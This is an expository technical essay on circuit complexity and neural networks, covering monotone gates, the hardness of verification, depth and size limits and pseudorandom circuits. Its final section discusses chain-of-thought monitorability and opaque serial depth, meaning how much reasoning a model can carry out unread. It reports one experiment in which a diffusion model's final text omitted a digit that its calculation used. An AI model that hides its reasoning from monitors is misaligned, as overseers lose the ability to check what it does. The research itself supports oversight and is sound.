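When x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x − y) is 1 if x is 1 and y is 0, and 0 in the other three cases. A ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1 and no bias therefore computes x AND NOT y. The small network in the first section contains such a unit, h₂ = ReLU(−x + z).

Any circuit of x AND NOT y gates can be written as a ReLU network with one unit per gate. Each unit is easy to understand, since it subtracts one number from another and replaces a negative result with 0. But deciding whether any input of 0s and 1s makes the whole network output 1 is NP-complete.

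To avoid this, a rule for the units has to keep the network inside one of the four easy classes. If units can have any bias, only the monotone and affine classes remain. No single threshold or ReLU unit can compute XOR, so for ordinary units the useful option is to make them monotone.

### Which questions monotone gates make easy

Monotone gates make some questions about the whole network easy to answer. We can check whether certain input values determine the output by running the network twice, once with all the other inputs at 0 and once with all of them at 1. If the two outputs agree, every setting in between must give the same output.

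Counting the inputs for which a network outputs 1 is still hard. Suppose corridors connect the rooms of a building, and each input is 1 if a particular room has a guard. The network should output 1 if every corridor has a guard in at least one of the rooms at its ends. This takes one hidden layer, with a two-input OR unit for each corridor, and an AND unit at the output. All the weights are 1. Putting a guard in every room always works. For three rooms in a row, the function is (x OR y) AND (y OR z), and 5 of the 8 arrangements work: the four with a guard in the middle room, and the one with guards only at the two ends.

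Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the arrangements that work is #P-complete in general. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even approximate the count to any desired accuracy, although a fast algorithm can do this for a single threshold unit. The approximation remains hard when no room has more than six corridors, but a fast algorithm exists when no room has more than five.

The guard example also shows why finding the smallest explanation is hard. If every room has a guard, the smallest set of inputs that settles the output is the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. Adding that same set is also the smallest change that flips the output when no room has a guard. Finding the set is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

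The table compares monotone networks with XOR circuits on questions from the first section. For questions that ask for the smallest set or change, "NP-complete" refers to the problem of deciding whether one of at most a given size exists.

| Question | Monotone network | XOR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output ever be 1? | Fast | Fast |
| On how many inputs is it 1? | #P-complete | Fast |
| Do these input values settle the output? | Fast | Fast |
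| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast |
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | NP-complete | Fast |
| Is this input irrelevant everywhere? | coNP-complete | Fast |

XOR circuits are easy to check because they can compute so few functions. They can't even compute x AND y. Unless the output is constant, it is 1 for exactly half of the possible input combinations, flipping any single input it depends on always changes it, and determining it requires knowing all of those inputs.

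Comparing two monotone networks is hard too. Suppose a lender replaces one monotone network with another and wants to know whether the new one approves everyone the old one approved. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove that this kind of question is coNP-complete for formulas of AND and OR gates. They find that it is easy only when all the gates can be built from constants and just one of AND, OR and XOR.

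A network of monotone units also doesn't need to be tested for monotonicity, because non-negative weights and monotone activation functions guarantee it. For circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, that test is coNP-complete, according to Böhler and colleagues. It is hard because it could also tell us whether any circuit C always outputs 1. We would test the circuit C OR NOT z, where z is a new input. If C always outputs 1, so does the new circuit, which is therefore monotone. If C outputs 0 on some input, then on that input the new circuit computes NOT z, which isn't monotone.

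### Complemented inputs make satisfiability hard again

The all-ones test works only if all the inputs can be 1 at once, which is impossible when a network receives both x and x′ = 1 − x. For example, the test gives a 1 for x AND x′, although no valid input makes it 1. As we saw earlier, monotone gates with complemented inputs can rebuild any circuit at no more than twice its size, so satisfiability is NP-complete for these networks.

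One-hot codes cause the same problem. A code with two options is an input and its complement, so a monotone network that takes many such codes can be as hard to check as any other network.

Beyersdorff and colleagues use a similar idea to prove that comparing monotone formulas is hard, but their new inputs are independent of the old ones. They start with an OR of ANDs that may contain negated inputs, because deciding whether such a formula is always true is coNP-complete. They replace every NOT x with a new input x′, which makes the formula monotone. A second monotone formula is true when every pair x and x′ contains at least one 1. Both inputs in a pair may be 1, but changing a 0 to a 1 can't make the first formula false, so it is enough to check the settings where x and x′ are opposites. The second formula therefore implies the first exactly when the original formula is always true.

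### Explaining a monotone classifier

*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives a fast algorithm for finding a set of input values that guarantees a monotone classifier's prediction and contains no unnecessary values. The algorithm runs the classifier only twice for each input variable and requires no knowledge of its internal structure.

Their example is a classifier that grades students. The score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. All marks are out of 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for the project, which gives a score of 9.5. The algorithm tries to free each mark in turn by testing its lowest and highest values:

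| Mark freed | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Is an A still certain? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5 | 9.5 | No | Keep it at 10 |
| Exam | 3.5 | 9.5 | No | Keep it at 10 |
| Homework | 9 | 10 | Yes | Leave it free |
| Project | 9 | 10 | Yes | Leave it free |

The explanation is that the student got 10 for both the quiz and the exam. In the last row, homework is free as well, so the test covers every combination of homework and project marks. Monotonicity guarantees that no combination gives a lower grade than the one with the lowest marks.

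The algorithm finds an explanation from which no input can be removed, but a different explanation might be shorter. Testing the inputs in another order can produce a different explanation. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether the number of explanations for a prediction exceeds half the number of inputs is NP-complete.

They compared their method with Anchor, a tool that uses heuristics to explain any classifier. On a bankruptcy data set, their method ran the classifier 24 times per explanation, while Anchor ran it 1,217 times. Anchor's explanations were also wrong in 64.1% of cases, meaning that some other input fitted the explanation but got a different prediction. On a diabetes data set, 18.8% were wrong. The new method's explanations can't be wrong in this way if the classifier is monotone in every input and the inputs can vary independently. The method could fail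 with complemented inputs, because it would change x while leaving x′ fixed.

### Small weights and shallow networks are still hard to verify

Restrictions that allow negative weights provide much less help. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study a question that is common in network verification: given limits on the inputs and outputs, does any permitted input lead to a permitted output? The inputs can be any real numbers, so the network can't rely on receiving zeros and ones. For ReLU networks, the question stays NP-hard under each of these restrictions:

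- The network has one hidden layer and one output.
- Each ReLU unit reads only one value, although linear units can add several values together.
- No unit of any kind reads more than two values.
- Every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, where c and d are any two positive numbers fixed in advance.

The proof for one hidden layer starts with an AND of ORs that each have three terms. The network adds ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) for each input x to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. This sum is the distance between x and ½, so for inputs between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The network then subtracts one unit for each OR. For "x or not y or z", the unit is ReLU(y − x − z), which is 1 when the OR is false and 0 when it is true. With n inputs, the total can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every OR is true. Checking whether the output can reach n/2 therefore solves satisfiability.

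If the weights can't be negative, this question becomes easy for a ReLU network with one output and a separate range for each input. The output is lowest when all the inputs are at their lowest and highest when they are all at their highest. Because the network is continuous, its output also takes every value in between. Running the network at these two extremes therefore gives the exact output range, however large or deep the network is, while restricting the sizes of the weights doesn't help in this way.

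### What verifiers can do with trained networks

A trained network may be far easier to check than these worst cases, and people can answer many questions about such networks with programs called verifiers. Verifiers use the fact that a network is linear once we know which ReLU units are on, so we can use linear programming to check quickly whether any permitted input gives a permitted output. Sälzer and Lange use this to show that verification is fast if the number of ReLU units is limited. But k units have up to 2ᵏ on–off patterns, which is about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰¹ for 1,000.

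To avoid checking most of these patterns, a verifier uses a method called branch and bound. It first calculates bounds on each unit's total. For example, suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is between 0.9 and 1 and y is between 0.8 and 1. The total is at least 0.7, so the unit is always on. The verifier splits the problem into two cases, on and off, only for units whose totals might be positive or negative. After each split, it calculates tighter bounds, which may show that other units are always on or always off in that case.

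Researchers compare these programs in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used a new way of eliminating cases, which cut the running time by more than half on one control problem. It won again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools on 3,618 questions about networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

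So some questions about large networks can be answered, but many of these concern only a small region of inputs, such as slight changes to one photograph, where few units can switch on or off. More complicated networks have to be much smaller to be checked. The competition's two transformer-based image classifiers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The verifiers had 100 seconds to find out whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 could change the classification.

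Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on a computer that rounds. An input might break a rule in exact arithmetic but not when the network runs, or the reverse. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues standardized the software that checks proposed counterexamples so everyone would get the same verdict. They acknowledge that this can't settle borderline cases for every computer.

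NP-hardness therefore doesn't stop people from verifying particular networks. But a verifier can run out of time before it finds an answer, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. A constraint can make the amount of computation predictable for the questions it covers. For example, some of the competition's questions are about whether networks used in database systems give larger outputs for larger inputs. A verifier has to search each trained network for violations, whereas monotone units would rule them out before training.

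## Do limits on size and depth bound what restricted parts can build?

A limit on depth alone hardly restricts ReLU networks, because two hidden layers can compute anything that more layers can. A limit on size restricts them far more, since small networks can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions. But some of the functions they can compute are as hard to predict as random ones.

### Two hidden layers are enough

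One hidden layer of ReLU units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but computing a function exactly can take more layers. Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that we can write any such function of n inputs by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 linear functions. Computing any such function therefore takes no more layers than computing a maximum of n + 1 linear functions.

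The knockout tournament described earlier takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers for n numbers. In 2021, Hertrich and others conjectured that no network could do it in fewer. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved this with a formula that finds the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three. The formula is half the sum of nine terms, five with a plus sign and four with a minus sign. One of them is

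max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) )

The first layer computes the three inner maxima and the second layer computes the outer one. For the inputs 6, 1, 3, 2 and 0, the plus terms are 12, 7, 9, 8 and 7, and the minus terms are 9, 8, 7 and 7. Everything cancels except the 12, which is twice the largest input. The other terms cancel in the same way for all inputs.

Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, used a computer search to show that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of twelve numbers. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found formulas for up to eight. They said it was completely open whether a fixed number of layers could compute the maximum of any number of inputs.

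A few months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a computer-checked version of one of their two proofs. One hidden layer isn't enough, because it can't compute the maximum of three numbers. The theorem also requires weights of both signs, since input-convex networks need more layers as the number of inputs grows.

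The proof translates functions into shapes, as does the proof of the depth bound for input-convex networks. The maximum of n numbers becomes a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. One hidden layer can add line segments to build parallelograms and slanted boxes. A second layer can add one more corner to a box, which makes a pyramid. Brunck and colleagues show how to add and subtract pyramids so that only the simplex and some flatter shapes remain. The flatter shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, for which the method has already produced two-layer networks.

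### How wide the two layers must be

*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives the smallest known two-hidden-layer construction that works for any number of inputs. To compute the maximum of N numbers, it uses about N²/2 units in the first layer and 2^O(N log N) in the second, compared with 2^O(N²) for the construction by Brunck and colleagues. For ten numbers, Zimmermann's formula still gives 56 units in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while a tournament needs about 30 units in four layers.

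A network may need far fewer units than Zimmermann's formula gives. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, constructs a network that finds the maximum of six numbers with layers of 17 and 41 units, while the formula gives 315,872 units for the second layer alone. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a layer of at least about N²/8 units to find the maximum of N numbers, or 125,000 units for 1,000 numbers. The minimum lies somewhere between these bounds, but nobody knows where.

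Rewriting an arbitrary network with two hidden layers can increase its size even more, because it may require many maxima. According to Bakaev and colleagues, the best known bound on their number grows like pⁿ⁺¹ for a function with n inputs and p linear pieces. With ten inputs and 100 pieces, the bound is about 10²² maxima. So a cap of two hidden layers excludes no function, but it may make some networks too large to build. The cap also doesn't make networks easy to check, since the hard cases Sälzer and Lange found have only one hidden layer. A depth limit does bound the number of sequential steps, which matters for opaque serial depth.

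### Integer weights bring the limit back

All these two-layer networks need fractional weights. Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023), in *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that if every weight is an integer, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers, however wide they are, so the tournament uses the fewest layers possible.

The proof relies on whether scaled volumes are odd or even. With integer weights, the corners of the shapes have whole-number coordinates, so multiplying the volume of a d-dimensional shape by d! always gives a whole number. This number is 1 for the simplex, but in the shapes that a network with k hidden layers can build, it is even for every face with 2ᵏ or more dimensions. The simplex for n numbers has n − 1 dimensions, so the network can build it only if n is at most 2ᵏ.

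*A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) turns this proof into an algorithm that is fast for any fixed number of layers. Given an integer-weight network that is too shallow for its number of inputs, the algorithm finds input values for which the network fails to return the maximum.

The restriction to integer weights is easy to avoid. Haase and colleagues point out that their argument doesn't rule out a shallow network that computes twice the maximum, because 2 is even. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, proves that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers. Halving the output weights then gives the maximum, which would take three hidden layers if every weight had to be an integer. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple of the maximum that two hidden layers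 with integer weights can compute is either 2 or 6 times the maximum.

Other restrictions on fractional weights also limit what shallow networks can do. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert proved in 2025 that if a prime p doesn't divide the denominator of any weight, a network needs at least log_p n hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. To find the maximum of 1,000 numbers in two hidden layers, every prime up to 31 must therefore divide the denominator of at least one weight, since 31² = 961 is less than 1,000. Floating-point weights have denominators that are powers of 2, which 3 never divides. Even with exact arithmetic, a network with such weights needs at least three hidden layers for the maximum of ten numbers and seven for 1,000. These bounds apply only to computing the maximum exactly, and a shallower network can approximate it very closely.

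### Counting small circuits

A limit on size restricts what a circuit can compute whatever its gates are, because there are only so many ways to connect a small number of gates. Suppose a circuit has n inputs and s NAND gates. Each gate reads two signals, each from one of at most s + n places. So there are at most (s + n)² ways to connect one gate and (s + n)²ˢ ways to connect them all. With 100 gates and 20 inputs, this is 120²⁰⁰, so about 1,400 bits can specify any such circuit. An arbitrary truth table for 20 inputs takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each row. Allowing all 16 kinds of two-input gates would add only 4 bits per gate.

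Claude Shannon used this kind of counting argument in 1949 to prove that most Boolean functions need exponentially many gates. Describing a circuit of 34,000 NAND gates takes about 25,000 fewer bits than writing out a truth table for 20 inputs, so fewer than one in 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the functions on 20 inputs has a circuit that small. For 100 inputs, most functions need more than 10²⁷ gates.

Limiting a circuit's size can also limit the work needed to answer questions about it, but only when the circuit is tiny. A circuit of s two-input gates can depend on at most s + 1 inputs, so we can tabulate its behaviour in at most 2ˢ⁺¹ runs. This is about two million runs for 20 gates but more than 10³⁰ for 100, even though a 100-gate circuit can be described in a few lines of text.

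### Limiting gate type, size and depth together

Shannon's argument shows that hard functions exist without identifying one. If we also limit the depth and the type of gate, we can identify XOR as one. Consider circuits of AND and OR gates that can each read any number of signals, where negations don't count towards size or depth. In two levels, the XOR of 100 inputs takes about 6 × 10²⁹ gates. In three levels, about 11,000 are enough. We divide the inputs into ten groups of ten, compute the XOR of each group and then compute the XOR of the ten results. Each of these two steps takes two levels, but if we write each group's XOR as an AND of ORs and the final XOR as an OR of ANDs, the two middle levels are both ANDs and merge into one.

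Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that it isn't possible to do much better. With a fixed number of levels d, the number of gates needed for the XOR of n inputs grows exponentially with the (d − 1)th root of n. His proof sets most of the inputs at random. An AND that reads many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0, which makes it constant. In a small circuit, this usually simplifies the bottom two levels enough that we can rewrite their ORs of ANDs as small ANDs of ORs, or the reverse. The upper of these two levels then merges with the level above it. Repeating this removes the levels one at a time, until the circuit depends on only a few of the inputs that are still free. XOR still depends on all of them, so the circuit can't compute XOR.

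In 1989, Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan used Håstad's method to show that small circuits of this kind can be learned from examples. Any Boolean function is a weighted sum of XORs of sets of inputs. For example:

x AND y = ½x + ½y − ½(x XOR y)

If a circuit has few gates and few levels, almost all the weight falls on XORs of small sets of inputs. We can estimate these weights from the circuit's outputs on random inputs and ignore the rest. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million sets of up to five inputs, compared with about 10³⁰ sets of all sizes. The method takes quasi-polynomial time: the number of steps grows like n to a power of log n, which is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than exponential growth.

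This is close to a legibility guarantee, because anyone can, without inspecting the gates, build a description of the circuit that is right on, say, 99% of inputs. But the circuit's behavior on the remaining 1% can be what matters. For example, an AND of 100 bits outputs 0 on all but one of its about 10³⁰ possible inputs. The description "always 0" is therefore almost perfectly accurate, but it misses the only input on which the AND outputs 1.

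Neither result applies to threshold units. One hidden layer of 100 threshold units is enough to compute the XOR of 100 inputs. Unit k fires if at least k inputs are 1, and the output unit gives the hidden units weights that alternate between 1 and −1, starting with 1. If three inputs are 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are, it is 0. Safran notes that the best known lower bound on the number of connections a shallow threshold circuit needs for XOR is only slightly more than proportional to the number of inputs, and that it has not been improved for decades.

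### Small, shallow and unpredictable

A 1997 result by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold gives a reason to expect that no learning method of this kind works for threshold circuits. They constructed pseudorandom functions that small threshold circuits with a fixed number of levels can compute. If certain standard problems in cryptography, such as factoring large numbers, are infeasible, nobody can feasibly tell such a function from a random one by running it alone.

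One version has a secret number for each input and one extra secret number. To compute the output, we multiply the extra number by the secret numbers of all the inputs that are 1. We then raise a fixed number to this exponent and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. For example, let the extra number be 3, the other secret numbers 5, 7 and 4, the fixed number 2 and the prime 23. The inputs (1, 0, 1) give the exponent 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, and 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 9. Changing the middle input to 1 gives the exponent 420 and a remainder of 4. Real versions use primes with hundreds of digits.

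Someone can run such a network on as many inputs as they have time for and still be unable to predict its output on a new one. This unpredictability also limits where proofs like Håstad's can work. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that the usual kind of lower-bound proof provides a fast test for telling functions with small circuits from random functions. No such test can exist for a type of circuit that can compute pseudorandom functions, so this kind of proof can't work for it.

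Reading the weights helps because the secret numbers are stored there, but we can remove this advantage by making the secret numbers inputs. Anyone can then list what every unit does without learning the secret numbers. Suppose the network outputs the function's values at many fixed points. Under the same assumptions, it is infeasible to find secret numbers that produce these values. This holds for almost every choice of secret numbers, unlike the worst-case results for satisfiability. So limiting the size and depth of threshold circuits can't guarantee fast answers to such questions, even if we exclude rare bad cases.

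### Small weights and short programs

Training usually includes weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero and so acts as a soft limit on their size. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects the size of a network's weights to the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it.

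Musat studies looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of some fixed step, up to a fixed maximum. We measure the weights in steps and add up their squares. Among all the networks that compute a given function, the smallest possible total is about K/log₂ K. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, this is about 50,000. Adding up absolute values instead of squares gives the same result. The proof has two halves:

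- **From a network to a program.** Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the total, so a small total means few nonzero weights. We can describe a network with N nonzero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ N bits each, and their values, which take only a few more. A program of fixed length can then run any network from its description.
- **From a program to a network.** The pattern of zero and nonzero weights in one matrix can store the program. The rest of the network is a general-purpose computer that reads this pattern and runs it.

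The theorem assumes that the memory can grow without limit and that the signals between units are exact. It also becomes accurate only as K grows. Most importantly, it concerns the smallest total that any network could achieve, not what training achieves. No algorithm can always find that minimum, because the minimum would give the approximate length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can compute for every function.

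A network with small weights that fits enough training examples is likely to do well on new data too. If the network halts on every input, gets all n training examples right, and its weights total N, then with high probability its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most about (N log₂ N)/n, plus terms that grow more slowly with N. For N = 10,000 and n = 10 million, the main term is about 1.3%.

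But small weights don't make the network readable. Musat's construction treats the whole program as one long number and uses that number to choose among all the patterns with the right number of nonzero weights. Olah's argument requires that the weights can be understood one at a time, but these can't be, because no single weight corresponds to a step of the program.

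## Can a depth limit bound how much reasoning goes unread?

A depth limit can bound how many sequential steps a language model computes between one piece of readable text and the next. It can't bound how much the model computes in parallel or ensure that the model writes down everything that influenced its answer.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or other programs can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to use this text on hard enough tasks, because it has no other way to carry out a long computation.

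### Why long computations pass through text

A transformer runs through its layers once to produce each token. Attention lets each layer use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. Signals can therefore move up to higher layers and forward to later tokens, but only the token the model writes carries the last layer's result back to the first layer. A calculation that takes 260 layers in a row needs at least ten passes through a 26-layer model, with nine written tokens in between.

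Each token also carries little information. Google's Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token carries at most 18 bits.

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models. Normalisation might count as its own layer or as part of another, and an attention layer takes more sequential steps than a linear layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary steps instead.

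### Counting elementary steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit with two kinds of gate. One kind combines two numbers with an operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum, and the other applies a function such as ReLU to a single number. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. A network's depth is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

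Without the condition on size, the definition could count a long computation as shallow. A lookup table can compute any function of n inputs in a depth of about n, though its size grows exponentially with n, so a model that ran in a loop a billion times would count as no deeper than its table. Similarly, we saw earlier that two very wide ReLU layers can replace a network of any depth. The condition makes little difference to today's transformers, because they have far more inputs than steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model can take in about 38 million numbers at once, while its depth is in the thousands.

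The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points in the computation that people can read, such as the written tokens. Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. All the values below are such upper bounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

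- **First hidden layer.** Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- **Second hidden layer.** Each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and applies ReLU (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
- **Output.** The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

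The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so extra units add steps only by making the sums longer. With 4,096 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum takes 12 steps instead of 2, and the total rises only to 29.

The same rules give these bounds for Gemma 3, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Layers | Bound | Bound for the longest text |
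|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each when it is 32,768 tokens long. Converting tokens to numbers and back takes another 48 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps in total. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep.

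Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their hand-calculated bounds. They used the program to suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their units for each token, are shallower than others. It gave 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, the mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers instead of 48, and they calculated its bound for a much shorter text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the program on later models and got the opposite order, with 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its units.

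### How the architecture changes the depth

Some architectures let a signal travel much further without becoming text. In the table, L is the number of layers (50 in the examples), T the number of tokens (65,536) and D the number of values the model holds for each token (4,096). The examples ignore constant factors.

| Architecture | Depth grows like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) | 1,400 |
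| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 790,000 |
| Latent reasoning for R steps | R × L(log T + log D) | 14 million for R = 10,000 |
| Persistent unreadable memory | no limit in terms of L, T and D | – |

In a recurrent network, a signal can pass from each token's state to the next, so the longest path grows with the length of the text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its last layer's values back into the first layer instead of choosing a token, so each reasoning step lengthens the path by a full pass through the layers. A model with persistent memory can store unreadable values in one conversation and continue processing them in later ones, so the path can extend across many conversations.

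The estimate for recurrent networks assumes that each update has to wait for the previous one. That isn't true of linear recurrent networks such as Mamba and DeltaNet, because two of their updates in a row are equivalent to one, just as two linear layers are. A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 16 rounds for 65,536 tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that these networks are only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even when run one token at a time. So requiring one component, the state update, to be linear does limit how deep the whole network's unread reasoning can go.

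Looping a transformer's layers k times before each token multiplies its depth by k. The added depth may be modest, since two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but a developer can add loops far more easily than layers.

### How much depends on what counts as readable

DiffusionGemma shows how far the result can depend on which points we mark as readable. It is a text diffusion model, which starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens together with a list of numbers for each position, which people can't read directly. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth both ways:

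| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as the ordinary model it is based on. The larger figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

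To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues restricted the numbers passed between revisions so that they could represent only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined these tokens in responses to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% matched or resembled a token at or near the same position in the final text, so the model was mostly passing on guesses at that text.

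This is good evidence for the smaller figure, but it applies only if someone reads the intermediate guesses. In one experiment, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers in which each term depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text didn't show a digit that the calculation needed. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on how Google designed and trained this model, and may not hold for others.

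### Deciding before training

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that people can apply before anyone trains the model. They count a point in the computation as readable only if it meets three conditions:

- **It starts from human material.** Training on text, code, images or other material that people understand has taught the model to produce the same kind of output at that point.
- **It adds no new kinds of output.** The model can't pass on invented symbols, averages of several tokens or raw internal values.
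- **The model still treats the output as the same kind of data.** A developer can't turn internal values into text and back again, and then count the text as readable.

They add that training must not pass gradients back through the output, as ordinary training does with the values between layers. Doing so would turn the output into a code that suits the next step, regardless of how it reads to a person.

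They give several reasons for developers to report the resulting depth. It depends only on the model's design, the training plan and how people will run the model, so a developer can consider it when deciding what to build. Depth is also easier to define than how well someone can monitor a model, which depends on the choice of tests. And a company that keeps its architecture secret could report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

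The measure also separates today's models from the designs that worry Sheffield and colleagues most. They found no openly available model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, so a model with 16 times as many is about twice as deep. If that continues and training budgets keep growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years. By contrast, a latent-reasoning model that takes 1,000 steps would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

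Because the rule is applied before training, it ignores what training does to the text. If training rewards a model only for correct answers and its reasoning gradually turns into gibberish, the rule still counts that reasoning as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict such a change before training. Conversely, the rule counts DiffusionGemma as deep, even though Engels and colleagues could read most of what it passes on. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such reading methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

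The bound on depth also depends on the rules for gates. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they replace the condition on growth with a flat limit of 10²⁶ gates. One gate can then do several operations at once, such as multiplying two inputs by fixed weights and adding the results. With this and some rearranging of the calculation, their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 calculated for the same model. Comparing depths therefore makes sense only when they are calculated in the same way.

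A large depth can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a simple normalisation so many times that it adds 12,200 steps to the model's depth. Each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hide complicated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### What a depth bound can't rule out

An upper bound on depth can support a guarantee because the true depth can't be higher, but it is hard to say which tasks the bound rules out. Under standard assumptions, some planning problems that a computer can solve quickly are impossible for circuits of moderate size whose depth grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Results like this describe what happens as problems grow, so we can't use them to determine which plans a model can make in 4,490 steps.

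A shallow computation can also be very large. A single pass over a long text does an enormous amount of work in parallel, and the pseudorandom functions in the previous section show that a few levels of threshold units can make a network's behaviour unpredictable. Opaque serial depth barely distinguishes one latent-reasoning model from thousands of them that exchange unreadable values. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation that models can do together without going through text.

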